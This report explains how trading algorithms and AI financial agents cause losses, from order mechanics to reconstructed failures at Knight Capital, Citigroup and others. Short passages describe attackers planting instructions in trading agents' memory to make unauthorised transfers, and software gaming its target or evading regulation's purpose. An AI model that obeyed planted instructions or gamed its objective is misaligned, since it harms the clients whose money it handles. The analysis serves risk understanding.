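# Harmful decisions by trading algorithms and AI financial agents: losses to individuals and markets, and how to limit them

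## How automated finance works and how a wrong decision becomes a loss

Automated finance is the use of software to make or carry out financial decisions. Banks and investment funds have used trading algorithms for decades. These are programs that choose or place trades under rules set or learned in advance. Robo-advisers are online services that choose and maintain investments for ordinary savers by rule. Companies also use software to approve invoices and move cash between accounts. The newest systems are AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Most run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text and can read instructions and news, reason in words and call other software.

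Any of these systems can make a decision that harms the people whose money it handles or others in the same market. The amount of harm depends on what happens between the decision and the loss. An order to buy shares is the simplest case to follow.

### What happens to an order

Suppose a savings app buys 25 shares of a company, XYZ, for a client. The app uses data (prices, the client's balance, perhaps some news) to make a decision and turns it into an order, which goes first to a broker. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, explains in *How Online Stock Trading Works* that the broker reviews the order against the law and the firm's own policies, then chooses where to carry it out. That may be an exchange, an alternative trading system outside the exchanges, or a wholesale dealer that often sells shares it already owns. Software usually does all of this, according to FINRA's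 *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025).

When the order finds a seller, the trade is made but not yet paid for. A clearing firm checks that both sides recorded the same price and number of shares, and it has one business day to make sure the shares and money change hands. For US shares, according to DTCC's *The Lifecycle of a Trade*, a clearing house also comes between buyer and seller and must complete the trade, so the seller doesn't have to rely on the buyer being able to pay. A mistaken trade settles like any other unless the exchange cancels it, so a firm whose program has bought far too much has about a day to find the money.

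*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, divides this path into pre-trade, execution and post-trade phases. The broker's review comes just before execution and is the last point at which stopping a bad order costs almost nothing.

### The order book, liquidity and price impact

On most exchanges, the order goes to a limit order book, which lists all offers to buy and sell that have not yet been filled or withdrawn. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard vocabulary. The bid is the highest price anyone is offering to pay, the ask is the lowest price anyone is offering to accept, and the spread is the difference between them. Depth is the number of shares waiting at a given price. A market order trades immediately against the best offers in the book, while a limit order sets the worst price its owner will accept and waits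 if nobody meets it.

Here is an invented book for XYZ:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $10.20 | | 400 |
| $10.05 | | 300 |
| $10.02 | | 200 |
| $10.00 | | 100 |
| $9.98 | 150 | |
| $9.95 | 200 | |
| $9.90 | 400 | |

The client's 25 shares cost $10.00 each, $250 in all, and the ask stays at $10.00. Suppose a program sends a market order for 600 shares instead. It buys 100 at $10.00, 200 at $10.02 and 300 at $10.05, for a total of $6,019. The cheapest remaining offer is $10.20, so the next buyer faces a price 2% higher even though nothing has happened at XYZ. The price change caused by an order is called its price impact.

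If the firm bought the 600 shares by mistake and immediately sells them back, the waiting buyers pay $5,962 for them. The firm loses $57 before fees, or about 1% of what it paid. A limit of $10.02 would have stopped the purchase after 300 shares and left the rest of the order waiting in the book.

Liquidity is how much someone can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Gould and colleagues use a more exact definition from the economist Albert Kyle, which has three parts: how little it costs to buy and quickly sell again, how large an order must be to shift the price, and how fast the price recovers afterwards. The table gives a rough idea of the first two but not the third, which depends on how soon new sellers post offers near $10.

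Real order books are thin too. *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) used Tokyo Stock Exchange records from 2012 to 2018 that identify the trader behind each order. In the most liquid stocks, the orders waiting at the best price typically added up to only about 0.01% of a day's trading volume. Most large orders in the data were between 0.1% and 1% of a day's volume, or ten to a hundred times as much. Big investors therefore use execution algorithms, which split a large order into many small ones and send them to the market over time (staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC, 2014).

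The Tokyo data fit a simple rule for the average impact of such an order:

impact = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

An order moves the price by about Yσ√(Q/V), where Q is the size of the whole order, V is the day's volume, σ is the stock's volatility that day and Y is a constant. If Y is 1 and the daily volatility is 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.2%, and an order four times as large moves it by about 0.4%. Within this range, the number of slices and the time taken make little difference. The rule holds only while the order is a modest share of the trading around it, so it no longer applies when a program sends everything at once and uses up the orders waiting in the book.

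Maitrier and colleagues shuffled the traders' identities and assembled artificial large orders from unrelated trades, and these moved prices just as the real ones had. They conclude that large orders move prices mechanically, and not, as economists commonly hold, because of the information behind them. The evidence is limited to averages in heavily traded Tokyo stocks, but if they are right, an order sent by mistake shifts the price about as much as one sent by an informed trader.

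### Borrowed money

Leverage, the use of borrowed money to invest, increases the percentage an investor loses when prices fall. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on margin accounts, in which a broker lends to a client against the client's securities, gives the example of a stock bought at $50 that falls to $15. An investor who paid in full loses 70%. One who put in $25 and borrowed the other $25 loses the entire $25 and, after selling the stock, still owes the broker $10 plus interest.

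US rules let an investor borrow up to half the purchase price. After that, the investor's own stake must stay above 25% of what the securities are worth, and many brokers require 30% to 40%. Suppose someone buys $16,000 of shares with $8,000 of borrowed money and the shares drop to $12,000. The 25% fall in price has halved the investor's stake to $4,000. That satisfies the 25% rule, which requires $3,000, but a broker with a 40% requirement needs $4,800 and may sell the shares without asking the investor. Those sales push the price down further, which may put other borrowers below their brokers' minimums.

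### Three generations of software

Three generations of programs make these decisions, and all three are still in use. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) describes how each entered finance.

A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that a person wrote, such as "sell if the price falls below $9". People can read the rule and predict what the program will do, but they have to supervise it closely because it has no response to a situation its author left out.

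For models that learn from data, the programmer supplies examples and a measure of success, and training finds the pattern. These models can use far more information than a hand-written rule, including news and satellite images, but it is often hard to say why one produced a particular answer. Some keep learning by trial and error while in use, and the AFM pays particular attention to these because their behaviour can change after the firm has tested them.

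LLM agents read text, plan and use tools. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls and returns the results, repeating this until the task is done. In trading, an agent might read a company's earnings report, look up its notes on earlier trades, write a plan, call the broker's order software, then check what it bought and at what price. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, contrast such agents with earlier models, which typically produced a forecast and left the next step to something else.

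High-frequency trading programs have long bought and sold without anyone approving each trade. LLM agents can also act without approval, and across a much wider range of tasks. Unlike programs that follow fixed rules, they receive both information and instructions as text, so they can mistake information for an instruction. The AFM describes research in which attackers planted instructions in the stored memory of crypto-trading agents, which could then make unauthorised transfers.

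| | Trading | Managing savings | Company finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Slice a large order by timetable; sell at a preset price | Keep 60% in shares and 40% in bonds | Pay an invoice that matches a purchase order |
| Models that learn from data | Forecast short-term prices; speed up or slow down an order as the market changes | Estimate risk and return to choose a portfolio | Flag likely fraud; forecast cash needs |
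| LLM agents | Read news, form a plan, place orders | Discuss a saver's goals and, with permission, act on them | Read bills and contracts, then prepare or make payments |

A single product can combine all of these. A robo-adviser might use an LLM to talk to the client, a learned model to estimate risk and a fixed rule to trade. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, found in research during 2024 that firms were increasingly using AI in robo-advice, algorithmic trading and investment research. Much of the use inside financial firms is more routine. Process automation was the most common application, at 79%, in the survey behind Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Agents still mostly work under supervision. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents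 to a 2026 UK survey had deployed agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy.

### Four ways to a harmful decision

The simplest cause of a wrong decision is a fault in the software or its input data. Suppose a data feed switches from pounds to pence, and a program misreads the change as a hundredfold rise in a share's price and sells the client's whole holding. The input can also be false information. In April 2025 an account on X with about 1,100 followers falsely posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. According to the AFM, the S&P 500 index of large US companies swung within minutes from 4.7% down to 3.4% up, then lost the gain when the White House denied the story. The AFM attributes part of the swing to trading models that had processed the rumour, though human traders could read the same post.

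A system can also work exactly as built and pursue the wrong thing. For example, a savings app whose software earns a higher score the more its clients trade might learn to send them alarming messages. The AFM uses the researchers' term "specification gaming" for cases where an algorithm meets its target in a way its designers did not intend. Better data or cleaner code would not help the app's clients, because the fault is in the target. Aldasoro and colleagues expect the problem to grow as agents become more capable. An agent told to maximise profit has no reason to avoid side effects that its goal does not mention, and it may find ways to follow the letter of a regulation while defeating its purpose.

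Drift is a gradual departure from what people intended or tested, and it can occur even when a system starts out sound and has a sensible goal. For example, a company's cash model trained on customers who paid within 30 days might keep recommending a small reserve after they begin taking 60 days to pay. Drift can come from changes in the world, as in this example, in the data, or in the system itself. The AFM warns that retraining can erode safeguards that worked in an earlier version.

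Finally, many sound systems can do damage by reacting in the same way. Suppose a thousand funds each sell once their losses reach 5%. The rule is prudent for any one fund, but the first sales can push all the others past 5%, so they sell too. Something close to this happened in October 1987, when many institutions were using computer models that sold automatically if prices fell below a set level. Aldasoro and colleagues describe how each round of selling set off the next, in what was then the largest one-day percentage fall in US share prices. Economists use the term herding when traders follow one another's trades instead of using their own information. Programs that act alike only because they share data or models are not imitating one another, and their behaviour is called correlated. A firm that tests its own system in isolation will not find this problem, since that system may have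 no fault.

These routes can combine in one event. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that agents that respond to the same triggers in similar ways could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives had drifted, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

### Fast losses, slow losses and who bears them

The mistaken purchase of 600 shares described earlier cost $57 to reverse. A program stuck repeating that purchase and sale ten times a second would lose $570 a second, or a little over $1 million in half an hour, if the order book refilled each time. Knight Capital, a US brokerage, had a runaway-order failure in 2012. Such losses grow quickly because the program makes many decisions before a person can react, and its trades are large relative to the available liquidity. Leverage speeds up losses further,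 because a lender may force a sale before the price can recover.

The traders who might absorb a burst of selling often cannot do so for long. Market makers, who earn the spread by offering both to buy and to sell, try to hold almost no shares. In the Tokyo data, they typically switched between buying and selling in under a minute. Pension funds can hold shares for decades, but they may not step in to buy that quickly.

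A slow loss comes from decisions that are each only slightly bad. Suppose a robo-adviser's portfolio earns 5% a year when a suitable one would have earned 6%. On $100,000, the difference in the first year is $1,000, which is easy to miss in an account that can rise or fall by $10,000 in an ordinary year. After 30 years, the client has about $432,000 instead of $574,000, though no single trade was an obvious error and no single day warranted an alarm. Drift and badly chosen objectives tend to cause slow losses, while software faults and correlated selling tend to cause fast ones. But some software faults also cause slow losses, such as a wrong fee setting that runs for years.

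Who bears the loss depends first on whose money was at stake. The robo-adviser's client bears the missing $142,000 unless a court or regulator makes the firm pay. A trading firm that loses its own capital bears the loss until it can no longer repay its lenders. When software pays a false invoice, the company loses the money.

Other people in the market can lose as well. Whoever buys XYZ just after the mistaken order pays $10.20 for a share that cost $10.00 a moment earlier, while the traders whose offers were already in the order book gain. A saver with a margin loan may lose even more. If a burst of faulty orders drives the price down for ten minutes and the broker sells the saver's shares during that time, the saver still bears the loss even if the price later recovers completely.

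## Fast trading failures reconstructed from official records

Exchanges and brokers keep time-stamped records of orders and trades, and regulators can demand them after something goes wrong. Regulators have published enough detail about a few fast failures to follow events minute by minute. The trading software in these cases followed fixed rules.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS router took in customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the router's failure back nine years.

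Until 2003, SMARS used a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares that the child orders had traded, and Power Peg stopped when the total matched the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg that year but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code. This left Power Peg with nothing to make it stop if someone switched it on, but Knight didn't retest it.

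The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote code for it that was supposed to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the yes/no flag that had once started Power Peg, so the same setting would now start the new function. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

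On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. Over about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. It lost over $460 million getting out of these positions.

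Much of the damage came from price impact, as with the mistaken 600-share order for XYZ but on a much larger scale. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, they made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%. Other investors trading these stocks got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, depending on whether they were buying or selling.

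Knight had a warning an hour and a half before trading opened. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., one of its internal systems sent staff 97 automated e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. The monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, raised no automatic alarm and lagged when volume was high. Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That left Power Peg on all eight servers, and more customer orders triggered it.

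Knight's loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10 million a minute, so if the loss had built up evenly, a cut-off after one minute would have saved about $450 million. This is only an illustration, because the $460 million is what Knight finally lost on its positions, and nobody has published a minute-by-minute figure. The first minute may have cost less than the average, since the attempted repair came later and made things worse. Even if the estimate were wrong by a large factor, a one-minute cut-off would still look worthwhile.

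A person could hardly have stopped the orders within a minute, given how long Knight's staff took to understand the problem, but an automatic limit could have. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the position was building up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, or about $148 million a minute at an even rate, so they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

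Knight had some pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. Most of them ran before orders reached SMARS, so they checked the 212 legitimate customer orders but not the millions that SMARS produced from them. One control limited how far an order's price could be from the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to the customer orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The SEC singled out Knight's failure to compare the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it.

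Knight had already had a similar but smaller accident in October 2011. One of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million when real trading began on Monday. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million over the 2012 failure. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule requiring brokers to control their market access.

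### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash happened two years earlier, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of it over the next fifteen. No economic news explained either move, and no comparable bug has been found.

The official account of the May 2010 flash crash is a report published that year by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes its central passages. At 2:32 p.m., in a market that was already falling and thinning out, a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was meant to protect shares the investor already held against a further fall. The report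 did not name the seller, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), like others before it, identified the fund manager Waddell & Reed. The firm said it had not intended to disrupt the market and was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day.

The seller used an execution algorithm whose only target was to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

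In a calm market, selling a fixed share of recent volume is a sensible way to keep a large order small relative to the trading around it. But high volume doesn't always mean that many people want to buy. Suppose 30,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program aims to sell 2,700 in the next. If short-term traders start passing the same contracts among themselves and volume doubles to 60,000, the target doubles to 5,400, though no new buyer has appeared. The extra selling pushes the price down, which makes short-term traders pass contracts on faster, and the added volume raises the program's target again. The program sold roughly 35,000 contracts in about 13 minutes, an average of 2,700 a minute.

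Kirilenko and colleagues examined who was on the other side, using the CFTC's records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. The records identified the accounts behind each trade, more than 15,000 in all. Among accounts that bought and sold all day while holding very little, they classified the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. On the three earlier days, the high-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of all volume, so they might have looked like a large source of demand.

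In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Most of the excess went instead to a third group, many of whom were probably arbitrageurs, traders who buy something in one market while selling its near-equivalent in another. They bought cheap E-minis and sold shares, which spread the fall in prices from the Chicago futures market to the stock market.

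Kirilenko and colleagues also compared how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second. High-frequency traders normally bought as the price rose and sold as it fell. They traded in statistically the same way during the crash, which offered little help against a sale this large. Shortly before the low point, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, just as the price dropped further. Market makers, who normally bought during small falls, changed their pattern. The researchers do not claim to identify causes, since prices and holdings affect each other, but their results are evidence against the idea that the fast programs malfunctioned or suddenly changed strategy.

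By 2:45:28 the buyers' side of the E-mini order book held fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of its depth that morning. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, and trading resumed with an auction. The price steadied and then began to rise.

Individual shares did worse for several more minutes. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level, and these now reached order books with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50.

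People still disagree about how much of this to blame on the big sale. The CME objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The square-root rule for price impact partly supports this objection. Even assuming a high daily volatility of 4%, an order for 1.3% of the day's volume should move the price by a little under 0.5%, but the E-mini fell nearly 5% in the last three and a half minutes before the pause. The rule may not apply to this market as it does to Tokyo shares, but the roughly tenfold gap suggests that the order was so damaging because the market was already fragile.

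A second candidate appeared in 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working in London, with spoofing, or misleading others about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program kept four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps away from the best offer and shifted them whenever the market moved. On 6 May 2010 it ran for more than four hours and modified its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, just before the steepest part of the fall. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the book. He later received a year of home detention after what the authorities called "extraordinary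 cooperation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, tested the case against Sarao using order-book data timestamped to the millisecond. They found the heavy imbalance of sell orders, but only at prices well away from the market. Over a variety of days, such distant imbalances had almost no relationship with later price moves. They concluded that Sarao's orders very probably did not cause the crash, and that the unsettled market and the size and style of the big sale were enough to explain it. They could not rule out that some programs monitored distant imbalances and withdrew because of them. Sarao's admission is weaker evidence on this point than it looks, because he made it in a settlement and no court had to weigh rival explanations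 of the crash.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a third paper titled *The Flash Crash*, offer another explanation. They present what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, which would have left the seller relying only on buyers in Chicago, even if there were plenty elsewhere. Basic facts of the sale were also disputed for a time. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never sent orders that would trade at once, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which do trade at once.

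The official report treats the five-second pause, which came immediately before the recovery, as the turning point. Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible cause, a change in trade data at about the same time. Published reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later since roughly the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices started to recover shortly afterwards. Traders may have pulled out because the prices on their screens no longer made sense, and returned once they could tell which ones were old. The paper presents this as a preliminary idea and acknowledges that the pause may have been needed before the data could recover.

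The best-supported account is still that the sale acted as a trigger in a weak market. But its two main sources, the official report and the Kirilenko study, are less independent than they seem, because the report drew partly on an early version of the study.

### Citigroup's London desk, 2 May 2022

Two British regulators investigated Citigroup's 2022 trading failure. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks' financial soundness. This time a person made the first mistake, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces it through each system.

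Citigroup bought MSCI World index futures from a client, and one of its traders in London set out to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk. The tool for working out the basket of shares was unavailable, so at 8:54 a.m. the trader used the order-entry system directly. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the basket's value. A unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

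The trader checked the size and saw −58,000,000, which looked right. That field should have multiplied the units by the index price, but the data feed that supplied the price was down, so the system used −1 instead. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were "hard" blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the other 646 were "soft" warnings, which a trader can dismiss. The soft warnings covered baskets above $100 million, single orders above $50 million and orders larger than 30% of a share's average daily volume. The one warning about the whole basket showed only that no total was available, because market data was missing that morning. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings", which dismissed all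 646 at once.

The hard blocks, which applied to any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, stopped 58 orders totaling $248 billion, out of 349. The system then displayed the value of the remaining basket, about $196 billion, and asked for a final confirmation, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
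| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The execution algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. It targeted the day's volume-weighted average price by cutting each order into slices and spreading them over the rest of the day. This probably saved the bank a great deal of money, since only a small part of the $189 billion reached the market before anyone noticed. The program still sold about $100 million of shares a minute and would have passed the intended $58 million in around 35 seconds. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its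 previous close.

Other controls suspended most of the orders while they were trading, but one important control was far too loose. It halted trading in a share whose price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

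The people assigned to watch the algorithms also failed to intervene in time. The usual team was on leave and had handed over to a desk that normally looked after outside clients. That desk did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. Its staff were telephoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the first desk at 9:31, some 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything.

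The trader found the mistake alone. At 9:07 they opened a risk report, expecting it to show that the bank had about $1.1 billion in positions that would gain if share prices rose. Instead it showed an $800 million position that would gain if prices fell, and the position was growing. The trader tried several times to cancel the orders before succeeding at 9:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

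A hard block on the total value of a basket would have rejected the $444 billion basket and prevented the accident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but nobody had extended it to London. A $4 billion limit catches only the most extreme errors, since it would still have let through a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader intended. The PRA, which had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls over the previous four years, also criticised it for testing each system separately and never following an erroneous order from one to the next.

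### False news and programs that read it

Bad information misled one trader in the Citigroup case, but false news can mislead a whole market. People often cite two episodes as evidence that programs that read the news make this worse.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share indices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes, once it was clear the report was false. The false tariff-pause story of April 2025 produced a much bigger swing, but by then it had spread beyond social media. The television channel CNBC showed it on screen, and Reuters ran a story based on CNBC's headline before withdrawing it.

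Some trading software very likely read these posts and traded on them, since trading firms have bought machine-readable news and social media feeds for years. The AFM partly blames such software for the price swings in 2025. But the case for blaming software for the swings rests mainly on how fast prices moved, and a person can also react to a one-line post within seconds. Once the price starts to move, stop-loss orders and trend-following programs will add to the move without reading the posts.

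To measure how much automated reading contributed, an investigator would need trading records by account, like those Kirilenko and colleagues had, and a way to tell which accounts traded on text. No such analysis is public for either episode. Researchers can test the effect of shared misinformation more directly in simulated markets, where they decide what each trader reads.

### How far the records reach

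Reconstructions work best inside a single firm. Knight's investigators could establish which server lacked the new code and what the old code did when the flag switched it on. The FCA could say with confidence that a basket limit would have stopped Citigroup's order, because $444 billion is so far above $4 billion. A whole market is much harder to reconstruct. As Aldrich and colleagues point out about the flash crash, nobody can rerun the day, and outside analysts do not have the code of the programs that were trading.

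Regulators write enforcement documents to show that a firm broke particular rules. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings, and Citigroup got 30% off its fines for settling. The times and amounts in these documents are probably reliable, since they come from system records, but the emphasis on missing controls partly reflects what the regulators had to establish.

These cases also don't show how often such failures happen, because regulators reconstruct the spectacular ones. Knight's $7.5 million accident with test data is on the public record only because the far larger one followed. The same is true of a $2.7 million loss at Citigroup in May 2018, when a desk sent the buying half of a paired trade to the market without the selling half. Nobody outside the firms knows how many losses of that size stayed private, or how many errors controls caught before any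 money was lost. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a failure rate or tell whether it has fallen since 2012.

No LLM agent took part in the three reconstructed failures, and nobody has shown that one traded on the false headline of 2025. Some of the lessons should still apply to LLM agents. An order that is far too large empties the order book in the same way whether a person, an old router or an LLM agent sent it, and a hard limit on order size works equally well against all three. The cause of a bad order may be harder to find when an LLM agent sent it. Investigators could trace Power Peg's behaviour to a few changes in its code, whereas an LLM agent's decision may depend on the exact wording of its instructions and of everything it has read that day.

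## Slow failures in portfolio models, robo-advisers and company pricing

Citigroup's trader noticed the mistaken sale within about 15 minutes, but faults in software that manages savings can last for years. The best evidence on these faults comes from company filings and from SEC settlements, in which firms usually neither admit nor deny the findings. The programs in these cases were quantitative models and fixed rules, not LLM agents.

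### AXA Rosenberg's missing conversion

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions, using a computer model that chose investments with very little human involvement. One part of the model rated companies, another estimated risk, and an "optimiser" weighed the ratings against the risks to recommend a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm began using a new version of the risk part. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), two programmers made a mistake in the code linking it to the optimiser. Some risk figures arrived as percentages and others as decimals, and the code failed to convert the decimals.

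The mistake affected risks that many companies share, such as those from being in the same industry or country. Suppose a portfolio has a 20% risk from events at individual companies and a 15% risk from owning too many oil shares. If the two are independent, the total risk is √(20² + 15²), or 25%. If the oil risk is entered as 0.15% instead of 15%, the total is barely more than 20%, so the optimiser does almost nothing to limit the oil shares.

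Nobody independently checked the programmers' work, and the simulations that the firm ran before launch missed the error. Clients noticed its effects and complained that their portfolios were doing badly and held too much in certain industries. By early 2009 a team in London was testing the model in response. In June 2009 an employee working on the next version compared it with the current one, got results that made no sense, and traced them to the missing conversion.

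The employee wanted to fix the error immediately. Barr Rosenberg, who had developed the model, told staff to keep quiet and wait for the new version, according to the SEC. In July, when a client asked about poor results, the firm blamed market volatility, which was easy to believe so soon after the 2008 financial crisis. The investment committee approved the change in September, though some members didn't know it fixed an error. In October, Rosenberg told the board he was not aware of significant mistakes. Another employee told the chief executive about the error in late November. Clients learned of it on 15 April 2010, after the SEC had announced that it was coming to examine the firm.

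A consultancy hired by AXA Rosenberg estimated, month by month, how much risk the error had added and what that risk had cost. The total was $216.8 million across 608 of 1,421 client portfolios. The firm repaid this sum and paid a $25 million penalty, and Rosenberg paid $2.5 million. The error had run for 26 months before the employee found it, and it continued for at most a little over four months afterwards. Most of the loss therefore probably built up before anyone concealed the error, though the SEC's order does not split the loss between the two periods. Investors also sued, and Insurance Journal (2011) reported a separate $65 million settlement.

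### Transamerica's unvalidated models

Unlike AXA Rosenberg, which had tested its risk model, Aegon USA Investment Management did not test the models it used to allocate clients' money. In 2010 it asked an analyst with a new MBA to build them. The analyst had never managed a portfolio and had no formal training in financial modelling. From 2011, sister companies under the Transamerica name sold funds and insurance-linked portfolios based on these models, and some of the marketing praised their "emotionless" investing.

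The SEC's *In the Matter of AEGON USA Investment Management, LLC* (2018) describes several warnings about Aegon's models. Internal auditors reported in autumn 2011 that the firm had no formal process for making sure its models worked. Managers estimated they could fix this by the end of March 2012. A risk employee objected to launching an income fund before anyone had validated its model by independently checking its logic, formulas and results. Aegon launched it anyway. Within three days of the launch, a quicker review found that the fund's allocations did not add up to 100%.

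Aegon corrected that and launched two more funds on versions of the same model. It did not begin a full validation until summer 2013. The validation found "numerous errors in logic, methodology, and basic math" in the income fund's model, and the total across all the models eventually exceeded 50. Some of the errors resembled AXA Rosenberg's. For example, a model contained 1.77 where the analyst had meant 1.77%, which is a hundred times smaller.

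Aegon stopped using the income fund's model in September 2013 without telling the fund's board or its investors. In March 2014, the prospectuses mentioned models for the first time, saying managers "may" use one, but by then the managers had dropped the models or were largely ignoring them. When Transamerica replaced Aegon as manager in 2015, it still did not tell investors about the errors.

The companies paid $97.6 million, including $36.3 million in penalties, into a fund that was divided among investors in proportion to the fees and commissions they had paid. This total does not measure how much the errors cost investors, and the SEC's order does not give that figure. A wrong allocation can earn more than the right one by chance, so some investors may have gained. Part of the money also went to people who had relied on an inflated track record when buying another company's strategies.

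### Two Sigma's altered models

At Two Sigma, a large hedge fund manager, someone could alter the models after they were in use. The SEC found in January 2025 that staff had recognised weaknesses in the models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023.

Jian Wu, who built some of those models, allegedly took advantage of the delay. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) describes a separate complaint alleging that Wu secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu had told Two Sigma that the models produced original forecasts, but the changes allegedly made them copy forecasts from the firm's other models.

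Copying is harmful because a fund combines forecasts to get more information than any one of them holds. When two models predict that a share will rise, the fund has reason to buy more of it, but if the second model only repeats the first, the fund buys more without having learned anything. According to the complaint, the changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, which cost some clients at least $165 million.

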